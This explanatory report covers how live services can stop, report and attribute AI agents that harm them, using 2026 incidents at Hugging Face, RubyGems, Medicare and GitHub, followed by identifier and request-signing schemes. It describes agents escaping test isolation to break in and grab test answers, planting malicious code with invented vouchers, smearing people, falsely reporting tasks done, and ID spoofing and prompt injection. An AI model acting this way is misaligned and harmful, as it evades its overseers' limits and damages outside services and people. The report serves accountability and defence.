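# When an AI agent causes harm on a live service: stopping it, reporting it and finding who is responsible

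## Agents, operators and live services: who can act when something goes wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or network requests. It can fill in a web form, publish a software package, send an e-mail or move money. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and holds the account it runs on. Many of the systems agents act on are live services, which other people are using. The companies and public bodies that run these services never agreed to deal with an agent, and may first learn of one when something breaks. They then need somebody to stop the agent, explain what it did and repair the damage.

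Later sections also use the following invented case. A booking service lets travellers and travel companies change hotel reservations online. An agent starts sending it 20 wrong changes a minute, such as moving arrival dates by a day or replacing double rooms with single rooms. Each request is well formed, so the service's software accepts it. The requests don't include the name of the person or company behind the agent. After an hour, the service has accepted 1,200 wrong changes, and hotels and guests are calling.

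The booking service may never have planned for customers who use agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying agents across organisational boundaries, warns that a company may assume it governs the whole of a system it built for human customers, even though someone else controls part of that system once a customer uses an agent.

### The parties around one agent

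A single agent can depend on several organisations. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran in a live laboratory environment while twenty researchers probed them for two weeks. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change or revoke its permissions. Two agents used Anthropic's language model Claude Opus, and the other four used Kimi K2.5, a model with openly available weights. The agents ran on virtual machines at the hosting company Fly.io and communicated with people through the chat platform Discord and the e-mail provider ProtonMail. If one of the Claude agents had damaged an outside website, the website's administrator would have had four companies and one owner to contact, with no obvious place to start.

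Names for these roles vary. The "owner" in that study is an operator, and the "provider" is a model vendor, the company that hosts the language model the agent calls. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "deployer" for whoever operates an AI system and serves it to users, which can mean the operator, the vendor or both. The user is the person who gives the agent its instructions. The user is often also the operator, but when a customer asks a travel company's agent to move a trip to Friday, the customer is the user and the company is the operator. A vendor is also an operator when it runs its own agent, for instance in a test.

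Applied to the booking example, the roles look like this:

| Party | Who it might be | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The travel company that runs the agent | The agent's instructions, tools and credentials, and whatever logs it keeps | The agent itself |
| User | The customer who asked for a change | The request and the agent's replies | Usually only that one task |
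| Model vendor | The company whose language model the agent calls | Model inputs and outputs, with time, session and account | Further model calls from that account |
| Hosting company | The firm that rents out the server | The customer's account, the machine and its network traffic | The machine or its connection |
| Platform | An e-mail or chat provider the agent uses | The agent's account and activity on the platform | That account |
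| Affected service | The booking service | Requests to its own system, their source addresses and any access token it issued | Further requests to its own system |

Everyone except the operator can only partly stop an agent. If the booking service cancels an access token and blocks a network address, the agent can still go on to other services, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues point out in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). If a vendor suspends the operator's account, the operator can connect the agent to another vendor's model. The hosting company can isolate a machine, but that may not contain an agent that reaches many tools and connected services. Participants discussed this problem at a May 2026 workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Even the operator may not notice when an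 agent starts further agents to do parts of its task, and Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that methods for detecting this were lacking.

### Actions without an account, an account without actions

The booking service can list every wrong change and when it happened, to the second, but it cannot tell which vendor's model produced the changes, in which session or for which account. In the model presented in *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026), the vendor records the input, output, time, session identifier and account for each call to its language model. It does not observe the agent's tools, the software around the model or anything that happens on an outside website. The paper calls this split between what the service and the vendor can see the "observability gap".

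When an agent makes wrong changes to reservations on a booking service, the model vendor's log may well contain the commands, because the agent typically makes such changes by having the model write them out. But the vendor has no reason to look at that session. It hosts a great many sessions at once, nothing marks this one as the cause of the trouble, and a complaint about altered reservations gives the vendor no efficient way to search for it. The 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation, stayed unattributed until the two companies' separate investigations connected.

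How much a vendor can see also depends on what it sells. A vendor that serves a complete agent, not just a model, is a deployer in Chan and colleagues' sense. They write that deployers can generally access all of a system's outputs, including tool calls, while a service sees only the outputs that concern it. They add that a deployer may choose not to collect or store inputs, to respect users' privacy. If an operator runs an openly available model on its own hardware, no outside vendor holds a log. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their proposed remedy, a canary, which is a distinctive signal in content the agent will read that the vendor can later find in its logs.

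Human intruders hide in the same way, as Chocron and colleagues concede, and investigators do trace individual cases through platform records, payment trails and legal process. But each case takes a separate investigation across several organisations, and Chocron and colleagues expect agents to cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them. This forecast is plausible, but the figures they cite for it are indirect. Reports of software vulnerabilities rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, faster than the US agency that catalogues them could keep up with, and the consultancy Gartner projects that 40% of enterprise applications will include agents by the end of 2026. Neither figure counts incidents that agents caused.

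### Identified, pseudonymous and unidentified agents

The booking service's options now depend largely on what it knows about the operator. An agent is "identified" if the service can name and reach the operator responsible for it. If the booking service knows which travel company operates the agent and has a phone number that somebody answers, it can ask that company to switch the agent off.

A pseudonymous agent has a stable identifier that does not itself reveal the operator. For example, the booking service might have issued the agent's access token to an account opened under an invented name. The service could recognise the agent when it came back, count its changes, block it and quote the identifier in a complaint, but it would not know whom to sue. Many online accounts provide only this level of identification. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*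 that some services can attribute an action only to a pseudonymous internet user and not to a specific legal entity.

A service has no reliable way to reach the operator of an unidentified agent, such as the one at the start of the booking example. An agent with a false identifier also counts as unidentified. A request can include the name of a well-known AI assistant, but any attacker can copy that text, as Chan and colleagues observe in their paper on IDs. A service that trusts it may accuse the wrong company.

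A service can ask an agent who runs it, but the answer is at best a lead. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, agents complied with people who were not their owners and were vulnerable to identity spoofing. In several cases, agents also reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

An operator can be identifiable without being publicly named. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for authenticating a legal identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it only to authorised parties, for example when legal action requires it. Chan and colleagues compare this to number plates and vehicle registries. The same agent can therefore be pseudonymous to the booking service but identified to a court. This helps with a later claim for damages, but it doesn't stop the agent from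 making the next 20 changes. Having a name may not settle who is responsible, since the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its work and the company that employs them could each bear part of the responsibility.

### Unintended harm and deliberate abuse

The travel company's agent may be confusing two date formats, or a rival may want the booking service to lose its hotels, and the service's logs could look the same in both cases. Chocron and colleagues call harm unintentional if the operator did not seek it, however severe it is and whether or not the operator is ultimately responsible for it. One of their examples, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's programming interface, is close to the booking case.

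The operator's intent matters because it affects who will help. A careless operator probably wants to know that its agent is causing harm, so a message to the right address may end the incident. A malicious operator will ignore the message or use it as a warning, and the service then has to turn to the vendor, the hosting company, the platform or the police. Malicious operators may still use large vendors, even though the vendors' records might expose them. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets.

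Hijacked agents are harder to classify. Suppose a hotel's web page contains hidden text that instructs visiting agents to alter reservations, an attack known as prompt injection. Chocron and colleagues count the result as unintentional harm, because the operator did not want it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, would not count it as an "SI control incident", where SI, or "super intelligence", is the agencies' term for advanced AI systems. Such an incident requires significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the limits the operator set, and actions directed by an adversarial source do not count as uninstructed. A laboratory could thus follow the definition exactly and record no control incident, even though the booking service received the same 20 wrong changes a minute. An operator's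 report of no such incidents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it used.

### Contact, response time and shutdown

Even a well-meaning operator can do little to help the booking service if nobody there reads incoming reports. An incident contact is a published address or programming interface where a service can report an agent and get an answer. It also lets the operator link separate complaints about the same agent. Chan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent malfunctions across many websites, several of them report it under the same identifier, and the deployer investigates and perhaps shuts it down, though they acknowledge that the deployer might not respond.

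A response-time commitment is a stated limit on how long the operator or vendor will take to act. It needs to specify which action the limit covers, because acknowledging the report, stopping the agent and explaining what happened are separate promises. An automatic reply could arrive within a minute while the agent keeps running all night. Shutdown support is the standing ability to stop the agent, and a promise to do so, when a valid report arrives. A contact without shutdown support can receive reports but can't stop the agent.

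Microsoft's *incident response workflow* for AI agents allows under 15 minutes to classify an incident and assign someone to lead the response, and under an hour to contain the most severe incidents, with a kill switch among the tools. At the rate in the booking example, 15 minutes means up to 300 more wrong changes and an hour up to 1,200. The workflow measures these times from when someone detects the incident. If the operator's own monitoring shows nothing unusual, the incident may go undetected until a person reads the booking service's report.

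### Statute, contract, voluntary guidance and proposal

Suppose the travel company promises on its website to stop any misbehaving agent within an hour. Whether the booking service can enforce that promise depends on where it comes from.

A statute binds people whether or not they agreed to it. Chan and colleagues, for example, cite Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act as an obligation to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system. That obligation would do little for the booking service. As Chan and colleagues note, someone who knows they are dealing with an AI system may still not know which one, let alone who operates it. An agent that sends changes to a website's programming interface may also not be interacting with a person at all. Other statutes set deadlines for reporting certain incidents, often to an authority and not to the harmed service.

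A contract binds those who accepted it. The booking service could require anyone who runs an agent, as a term of access, to supply a working incident contact and stop the agent within 30 minutes of a report. If the travel company accepted that term and then took three hours to stop its agent, the service could claim a breach of contract. It may have no such claim against an operator who never accepted the terms. The booking service also normally cannot enforce the operator's separate contract with its model vendor. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop saw a need for stronger contract provisions on incident notification and vendor responsibilities, which suggests that many existing contracts are weak on these points. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin on the workshop's findings, lists as future work clarifying responsibilities "across model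 developers, deployers, and users", a list of parties that omits outsiders who are harmed.

Voluntary guidance sets out what a competent organisation should do and attaches no penalty of its own. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary key practices, which include shutting down undesired activity and coordinating with affected parties. They are meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and they may also apply to those that deploy them. The booking service would benefit from the guidance, but the agencies did not write it for companies in that position. The co-founder of the security company Mitiga makes this complaint in an opinion piece for TechRadar, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* His firm has an interest in the matter, but the document supports his point about the intended readers. Earlier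 guidance, issued by the cybersecurity agencies of five countries in May 2026 and summarised in Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, is also written for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents.

Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight indirectly. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an article by the lawyer Frances Green in National Law Review, describes the October practices as voluntary and expressly not legal guidance. Green nevertheless expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether an AI deployment was reasonable. If a court used them that way, an operator with no means of shutdown would find it harder to defend itself. Her benchmark claim is a prediction, and she cites no ruling that has applied the practices this way.

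The identifiers that Chan and colleagues describe are a proposal, which nobody has to follow yet. Each running instance of an AI system would have a unique string, with information attached such as past incidents. They recommend only "limited experimentation" and would let agents without an identifier keep their access to services. The booking service could make identifiers a condition of access for its own customers by refusing reservation changes from agents that don't carry one. A government could also require identifiers by law, an option Chan and colleagues discuss for large financial transactions.

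## How incidents in 2026 went, from first harm to a named operator

Incidents like the booking service's have happened. In 2026, agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, flooded the software registry RubyGems with packages, gained access to Australia's Medicare portal, tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer. People affected by such an incident want to know who noticed it, who stopped the agent, how the operator was identified and when the affected service found out. Hugging Face learned the operator's name nine days after the break-in began. RubyGems appears to have waited four months and then learned the name from outside researchers.

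### Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents in the test ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI intended to keep the agents in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI was both the operator and the model vendor, so one company held records that the booking service would have to gather from several.

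OpenAI dates the main events as follows in its technical report on the incident:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents in OpenAI's tests reach the public internet |
| 11 July | They first obtain data from Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
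| 19 July | An alert inside OpenAI leads staff to stop the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself when its software for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model, flagged it, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff then fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

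By 16 July, Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail from a log of more than 17,000 events, and it knew that an autonomous system of agents had produced them. It did not know which model the agents used or whether a vendor hosted it. Its analysts first tried to study the log with commercial models, but the vendors' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The analysts switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on their own hardware, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. They still could not name the operator, so the "observability gap" that Chocron and colleagues describe affected even a victim with excellent logs and plenty of AI expertise.

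Hugging Face could stop the agents only on its own systems. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended and about five and a half hours after its own alert. It blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. When an operator of this size says it has stopped the agent, it may mean that it has stopped some runs, blocked the test or shut down all work with the models, so the affected service should ask which.

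The companies discovered the link between them almost by accident. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' actions inside OpenAI's infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account at the third company. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a summary of a talk OpenAI gave in August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) also reports that OpenAI realised it was responsible only when it heard that the credentials were no longer valid.

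This sequence reflects less well on OpenAI than the first public account did. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The team had found anomalous activity on its own, but it needed Hugging Face's evidence to know whom the agents had harmed.

Accounts of the first contact differ by a few days. OpenAI gives 17 July and Willison 16 July, but The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report, says the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. Most of the difference arises because there were two contacts with different purposes. In the first, OpenAI was a customer worried about its own data. Hugging Face learned about the operator only in the second, so 20 July counts as the date of notice. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but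 did not specify them.

By then Hugging Face had called the FBI, according to Reuters' sources. Its chief executive said on 21 July that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. A victim that doesn't know which operator to call has good reason to go to the police, so an operator that stays silent for a week may face a criminal complaint even if it was only careless.

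#### Warnings before the intrusion

Nine days also understates how long OpenAI had to act. Around 26 May, an internal team had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to the same cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline, rebuilt it and limited the requests agents could send it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

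OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how significant the agents' messages to one another were. So the monitoring worked at least twice before the Hugging Face break-in, and the failure was in how people responded to the alerts. A service that asks an operator whether it monitors its agents should also ask who has the authority to stop a run and what evidence they need to do so.

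My count of nine days leaves out two earlier dates that a stricter count of unauthorised use would include. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used someone's publicly exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. On 26 May, other agents used such credentials to create a repository and small web applications on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected with the July intrusion.

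By 28 July, OpenAI had found that during the Hugging Face incident the agents had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. They had used two of the accounts only to read data. OpenAI said it would keep notifying the owners of such services directly, and it eventually notified more than 100 organisations.

### RubyGems

In May 2026, newly created accounts uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, the standard public registry for code packages in the Ruby programming language. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026), a reconstruction by outsiders, is the best-dated record of the incident. It draws on the packages, which are public, and on conversations with RubyGems.

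| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May | Earliest package that the researchers attribute to an OpenAI agent |
| 11–12 May | Agents submit more than 2,000 packages |
| 12 May | RubyGems suspends new registrations |
| 13 May | RubyGems reports that the flood has stopped, and removes more than 500 malicious packages |
| 16 May | Registrations reopen |
| 26–27 May | Agents publish five more packages |
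| 18 June | Agents upload another 83 |
| 11 September | The researchers publish their attribution to OpenAI |

The registry's defenders noticed the flood within a day. The security company Mend reports in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* that its product flagged more than 120 malicious packages on 11 May. Mend estimates that the whole flood involved tens of thousands of packages from thousands of accounts, far above the researchers' figure of 2,000. Neither number establishes the size of the incident, because Mend was advertising a product and the researchers counted only packages they attributed to these agents.

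RubyGems stopped the flood by removing packages and closing registration for four days, which also shut out newcomers with harmless packages. Agents returned ten days after registration reopened, and again in June. RubyGems could only block them, since it had nobody to ask to switch them off.

Those who responded disagreed about what was happening. A member of the security team called it a major malicious attack. A board member of Ruby Central, quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack*, called it a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign". The packages fetched information from the websites of UK local authorities, and security companies could not see why anyone would go to such lengths for documents that were already public. In hindsight, the lack of a purpose that would make sense for a human criminal was a clue that an agent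 was working on a research task, but it did not show whose agent it was.

#### How strong is the link to OpenAI?

Kitts and colleagues first examined the packages' text. An AI-text detector gave the packages they tested a rating of entirely AI-generated, but they acknowledge that this is no evidence of which company was behind them. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen listed "oai" as their author, and one gave a contact address beginning with "openai". Anyone could have typed those letters, so they are weak evidence on their own.

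Better evidence came from another incident, in which a swarm of agents used a little-known German wiki as a message board. OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the agents on RubyGems had accessed 49 of the same files as the agents on the wiki. The May packages mostly targeted different files, but the files were similar in kind and the retrieval methods were the same. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026), a commentary on the researchers' report, describes this overlap as the most convincing part. I agree, because a prankster in May could have imitated a name but could hardly have copied behavior that became public only in September.

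OpenAI then confirmed part of this account. In a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it said its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet, carry out "benign tasks" and retrieve public information. It promised to keep investigating as part of a broader review. The statement establishes that OpenAI operated agents on RubyGems. It does not confirm the number of packages or address the most serious allegation, that agents tried to steal the keys RubyGems users use to prove their identity to the registry.

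The word "benign" is hard to reconcile with what the researchers found. They report that agents ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a separate documentation site, and Willison quotes a comment in one package in which the agent labelled its own code a "malicious crawler". The task may well have been benign, in that somebody wanted an agent to look up council documents, but an agent can use harmful methods for a benign task, and the methods matter to the people running a service. Kitts and colleagues could not see the agents' reasoning and do not know whether the attempt to steal keys succeeded.

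OpenAI apparently did not contact RubyGems before the researchers published, though this is only the researchers' understanding from conversations with people in the RubyGems community. If so, Willison thinks either OpenAI could not find the episode in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents had given it reason to look, or it found the episode and chose not to tell RubyGems. It is unclear from OpenAI's statement which explanation is right.

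The weakness that the agents tried to exploit on 12 May was new at the time. RubyGems published its fix on 22 July, after someone had found the problem independently. For those 71 days, OpenAI's records may have contained a description of an unrepaired flaw in a widely used software registry. If OpenAI had reported the flaw promptly, RubyGems might have been able to repair it in May and warn users to replace their keys.

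### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an agent accessed the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later.

People notice a flood of packages or 1,200 wrong hotel bookings, but access to a portal can go unnoticed. If an agent logs in, reads something and leaves, the service may receive no complaints from the public and have no reason to search its records, so it depends much more on the operator to report the access. A delay in reporting can also mean that evidence is lost. An agency that kept detailed access logs for 60 days, for example, would have deleted the entries for 18 June more than three weeks before the notice came. If an agent had seen personal records, the people concerned would also have gone twelve weeks without a warning.

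### The UK AI Security Institute's test agent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In late July 2026 it was running agents on a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and the vendors' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. AISI was the operator, and Anthropic and OpenAI were the model vendors.

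In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project on GitHub and invented several people to vouch for it. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. The first person known to have raised the alarm was a bystander, Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. He warned the project's maintainer that the change contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent then tried to discredit him from a second false account, but the maintainer refused the change.

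Demir and the maintainer could protect the project, but all they could see of the operator was a set of invented people. AISI learned of its incident from its own security monitoring, which flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. This was fast compared with the other responses in this section, but it came three days after the unsanctioned activity began, because AISI had not built monitoring to watch the test as it ran. AISI concedes this, and also that in several instances the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

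The material the agent had left on GitHub remained after the runs ended. The agent had posted instructions inviting other agents to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents had found and used them. AISI therefore notified GitHub, which was well placed to help because it controlled the accounts on both sides of the agent's conversations with users. Together they removed the material and informed the GitHub users with whom the agent had interacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties.

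AISI says only that it notified GitHub before publishing. SC Media dates AISI's first disclosure to 4 August, so GitHub probably heard within a week of the alert. Nobody had to trace the operator, because it caught its own agent and came forward. The case shows roughly what a harmed service can hope for when the operator is competent, well staffed and willing to be embarrassed.

### The matplotlib maintainer

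In February 2026 an AI agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh described the incident in his own post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. As the target, he noticed the harm without any monitoring, but he had no one to complain to because the agent used its own accounts, which did not lead to a person.

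The operator later made contact anonymously. By Shambaugh's account, this person described the agent as a social experiment and did not explain why it kept running for six days after the attack. The operator had switched between models from several vendors, so that no one company's records would show everything the agent did.

Shambaugh therefore got an explanation but not the operator's name. The agent stayed pseudonymous, and its operator could decide how much to reveal. Once the facts are out, regulators and the risk to its reputation push a laboratory towards disclosure. A private person running an agent from a rented machine faces much less of that pressure, and if this operator had stayed silent, Shambaugh might never have learned anything.

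### Manifold's ledger of 59 incidents

Five cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and these were chosen partly because people wrote about them. In Manifold Security's ledger of 59 incidents, the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. Manifold sells security products and benefits commercially if the problem looks large, which is a reason to check its entries before relying on them.

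The 70 days also should not be used to estimate how long the booking service would wait for a call, because public disclosure and private notice can happen at different times. Public disclosure came one day after private notice at Hugging Face, while RubyGems apparently received no private notice from the operator. In another case, a service might learn the truth in a week while the public waits three months.

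The median delay is also biased in the other direction, because it includes only incidents that someone has disclosed. If an agent misbehaved in June and its operator is still silent in October, the incident is left out, although its delay is already longer than 70 days. Incidents that nobody discovers are never counted. The median for all incidents would probably be longer.

The count of 59 depends on how one defines a single incident. AISI reported 19 actions in 10 runs as one incident. Another compiler could reasonably have listed each affected project or person separately, which could change both the total and the median. I think the ledger is good evidence that delays of two months or more are common among *disclosed* incidents, but weak evidence for any particular number of days.

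### Delays compared

The delays below are measured from the first harmful action in each case: when data was first taken from Hugging Face's production systems, when the main flood began at RubyGems, when the Medicare portal was accessed, when the unsanctioned activity began at AISI, and when the post about Shambaugh was published. A dash marks a step with no reliable date.

| Case | Until the agent stopped | Until the affected party was told | Until the operator was publicly named |
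|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2 days on its own systems; 8 days until OpenAI began ending the tests | 9 days | 10 days |
| RubyGems | 2 days for the flood; last known uploads after 38 days | No known notice from OpenAI before the researchers' report at 123 days | 123 days |
| Medicare portal | – | 84 days | – |
| AISI's test agent | 3 days | GitHub: probably 10 days or less | 10 days |
| Matplotlib maintainer | At least 6 days | The operator made contact anonymously | No public name when the operator came forward |
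| Manifold's ledger, median of 59 incidents | – | – | 70 days to public disclosure, which need not name the operator |

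## Giving an agent an identifier, and deciding whether to require one

In most of the 2026 cases, the people affected could describe what an agent had done long before they could name its operator. An identifier could help them find the operator sooner. If the booking service's agent had sent the same identifier with each of its 1,200 wrong changes, staff could have separated those changes from that day's other traffic, reversed them together and refused the next one without blocking anyone else.

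To help the operator too, the identifier must be different for each of the travel company's agents, so that the company knows which one to switch off. It must be hard to invent or copy, or the service may accuse the wrong company. It must also lead to somebody who can act, usually through a contact listed with it. The records behind it must be kept after the agent is gone, because a service may learn of an incident only months later, as happened with Australia's Medicare portal.

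### An identifier for one running instance

Chan and colleagues (2024) divide an ID into an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which can be any information that might matter to someone dealing with the instance. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one interaction history. Two sessions with the same model count as two instances because they may have received different instructions, or one may have been compromised by prompt injection while the other works properly.

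In the basic version, the identifier has two parts. All instances of a system share the first part, and the second is unique to each instance. Suppose a travel company runs 40 instances of the same system. If the identifiers in complaints have many different second parts, the system itself probably has a fault. If they all have the same second part, the company can stop that instance and leave the other 39 running.

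Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that an ID start with three attributes: a system card (a document describing the system and how its developer tested it), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. These don't include an incident contact, which a harmed service would want first. An ID could also include certifications, test results or the deployer's name. Some information suits only certain readers. Chan and colleagues would attach a user identifier only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent operates critical infrastructure.

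The links between instances matter because agents delegate. If the agent in the booking example starts ten more agents, one per hotel, the booking service sees eleven identifiers. Without links, the travel company might stop only the agent named in the first complaint while the other ten carry on. Chan and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent directs sub-agents, some hosted by other companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each caller's ID with the call record, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues claim only a modest benefit in this case, because the police could trace network addresses instead and IDs might only save them time.

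A deployer can record a link only if it sees the new instance start. It sees this when a user opens a new chat, but not when a user combines two sessions in software on their own machine. A user can also break a link by copying the contents of an old session into a new one.

### Naming the human and telling agents apart

A service trying to identify an agent may want to establish either its thin identity or its thick identity, terms used in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026). Thin identity links an agent's action to the human it acted for, much as banks must know who is behind an account. Thick identity distinguishes one AI agent from another as an actor with its own stable, coherent goals.

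Their opening story shows why the second is difficult. An agent offers to speed up a user's home internet connection, and the user accepts. The agent then makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI comes to the user's door because something in the group used a defence contractor's network. The small agents that scouted the neighbourhood no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorised the connection.

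Arbel and colleagues think thin identity won't be enough, because agents will take many decisions that no human knows about. They want the law to be able to penalise an agent directly, for instance by taking its money or computing power, but this deters harm only if the penalty falls on the right agent. They propose an "A-corp", a company that identifiable humans own and AI systems run, and which can act only through a digital certificate. The AI systems running it would have a reason to share the certificate only with systems that have the same goals, because the company could lose its assets if they shared it carelessly, and badly organised A-corps would run out of money.

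This mechanism depends on agents taking the possible loss of assets into account when they plan, and on a legal form that legislators would have to create. If an agent acts without a certificate, a harmed service also has no trail to follow to the A-corp's owners.

The booking service needs to establish thin identity first, because a person or company will have to stop the agent and pay for the damage. Chan and colleagues' instance identifier helps with a more limited version of the other identification task, since it distinguishes one session from another but doesn't show whether the two share a goal. Arbel and colleagues include these IDs among the approaches that could solve the thin identity problem, but the IDs can do that only if someone keeps a record linking the session to an account and the account to a real name.

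### Three ways an identifier can fail

A service that receives an ID needs to know that the ID is the one its author created, that the claimed author created it, and that it belongs to the agent making the request. Chan and colleagues derive one attack from each condition.

Tampering means altering a genuine ID on its way to the service, for example by replacing the instance number. The usual defence is TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, which lets the receiver detect changes made in transit. But TLS protects only the connection, and many websites pay a network company to receive their traffic. That company decrypts each request before passing it on, so the website has to trust the company not to alter the ID.

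A forged identifier is one that an attacker invents and attributes to a real company. A rival of the travel company could label its own agent with the travel company's name, misleading the booking service about whose agent it is. The travel company can defend against this by digitally signing its IDs with a private key that only it holds. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. The booking service still has to know that the public key belongs to the travel company, which a trusted third party could confirm.

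In the third attack, the attacker gets past that signature by copying a properly signed ID and attaching it to a different agent. Something similar happened in the UK AI Security Institute's test, where one agent left instructions for reusing its GitHub accounts and later agents followed them. Chan and colleagues propose binding the ID to each output, which on the web means signing every request. C2PA, a standard for tracing where images and other media come from, similarly binds a signed statement to a file.

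None of these defences shows that the ID is accurate. A deployer can sign an outdated system card or link to the wrong incident database, and the ID will still pass every technical check.

### One signed request, step by step

In February 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing selected parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth, which engineers at Cloudflare and Google proposed to the IETF, applies that standard to bots and agents. The steps below follow the 2025 draft of Web Bot Auth, so some details may have changed.

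Suppose the travel company's agent wants to move a guest's arrival to Friday:

1. The travel company creates a private key and a public key. It keeps the first secret and publishes the second in a key directory, a file at a standard location on its own website.
2. The agent's software prepares the request and adds a header called Signature-Agent, which names the website that holds the directory.
3. The software lists what it will sign. The list includes the booking service's host name and the Signature-Agent header, along with the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the key and a label that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth. It can also include a random number for one-time use.
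4. The software arranges these items in a fixed order, signs the resulting text with the private key, and sends the list and the signature in two more headers.
5. The booking service reads the website's name, fetches the directory over HTTPS or uses a saved copy, and finds the public key that matches the fingerprint.
6. The service rebuilds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed item. The service should also reject the request if it has expired, if it was addressed to another host, or if the one-time number has already appeared.

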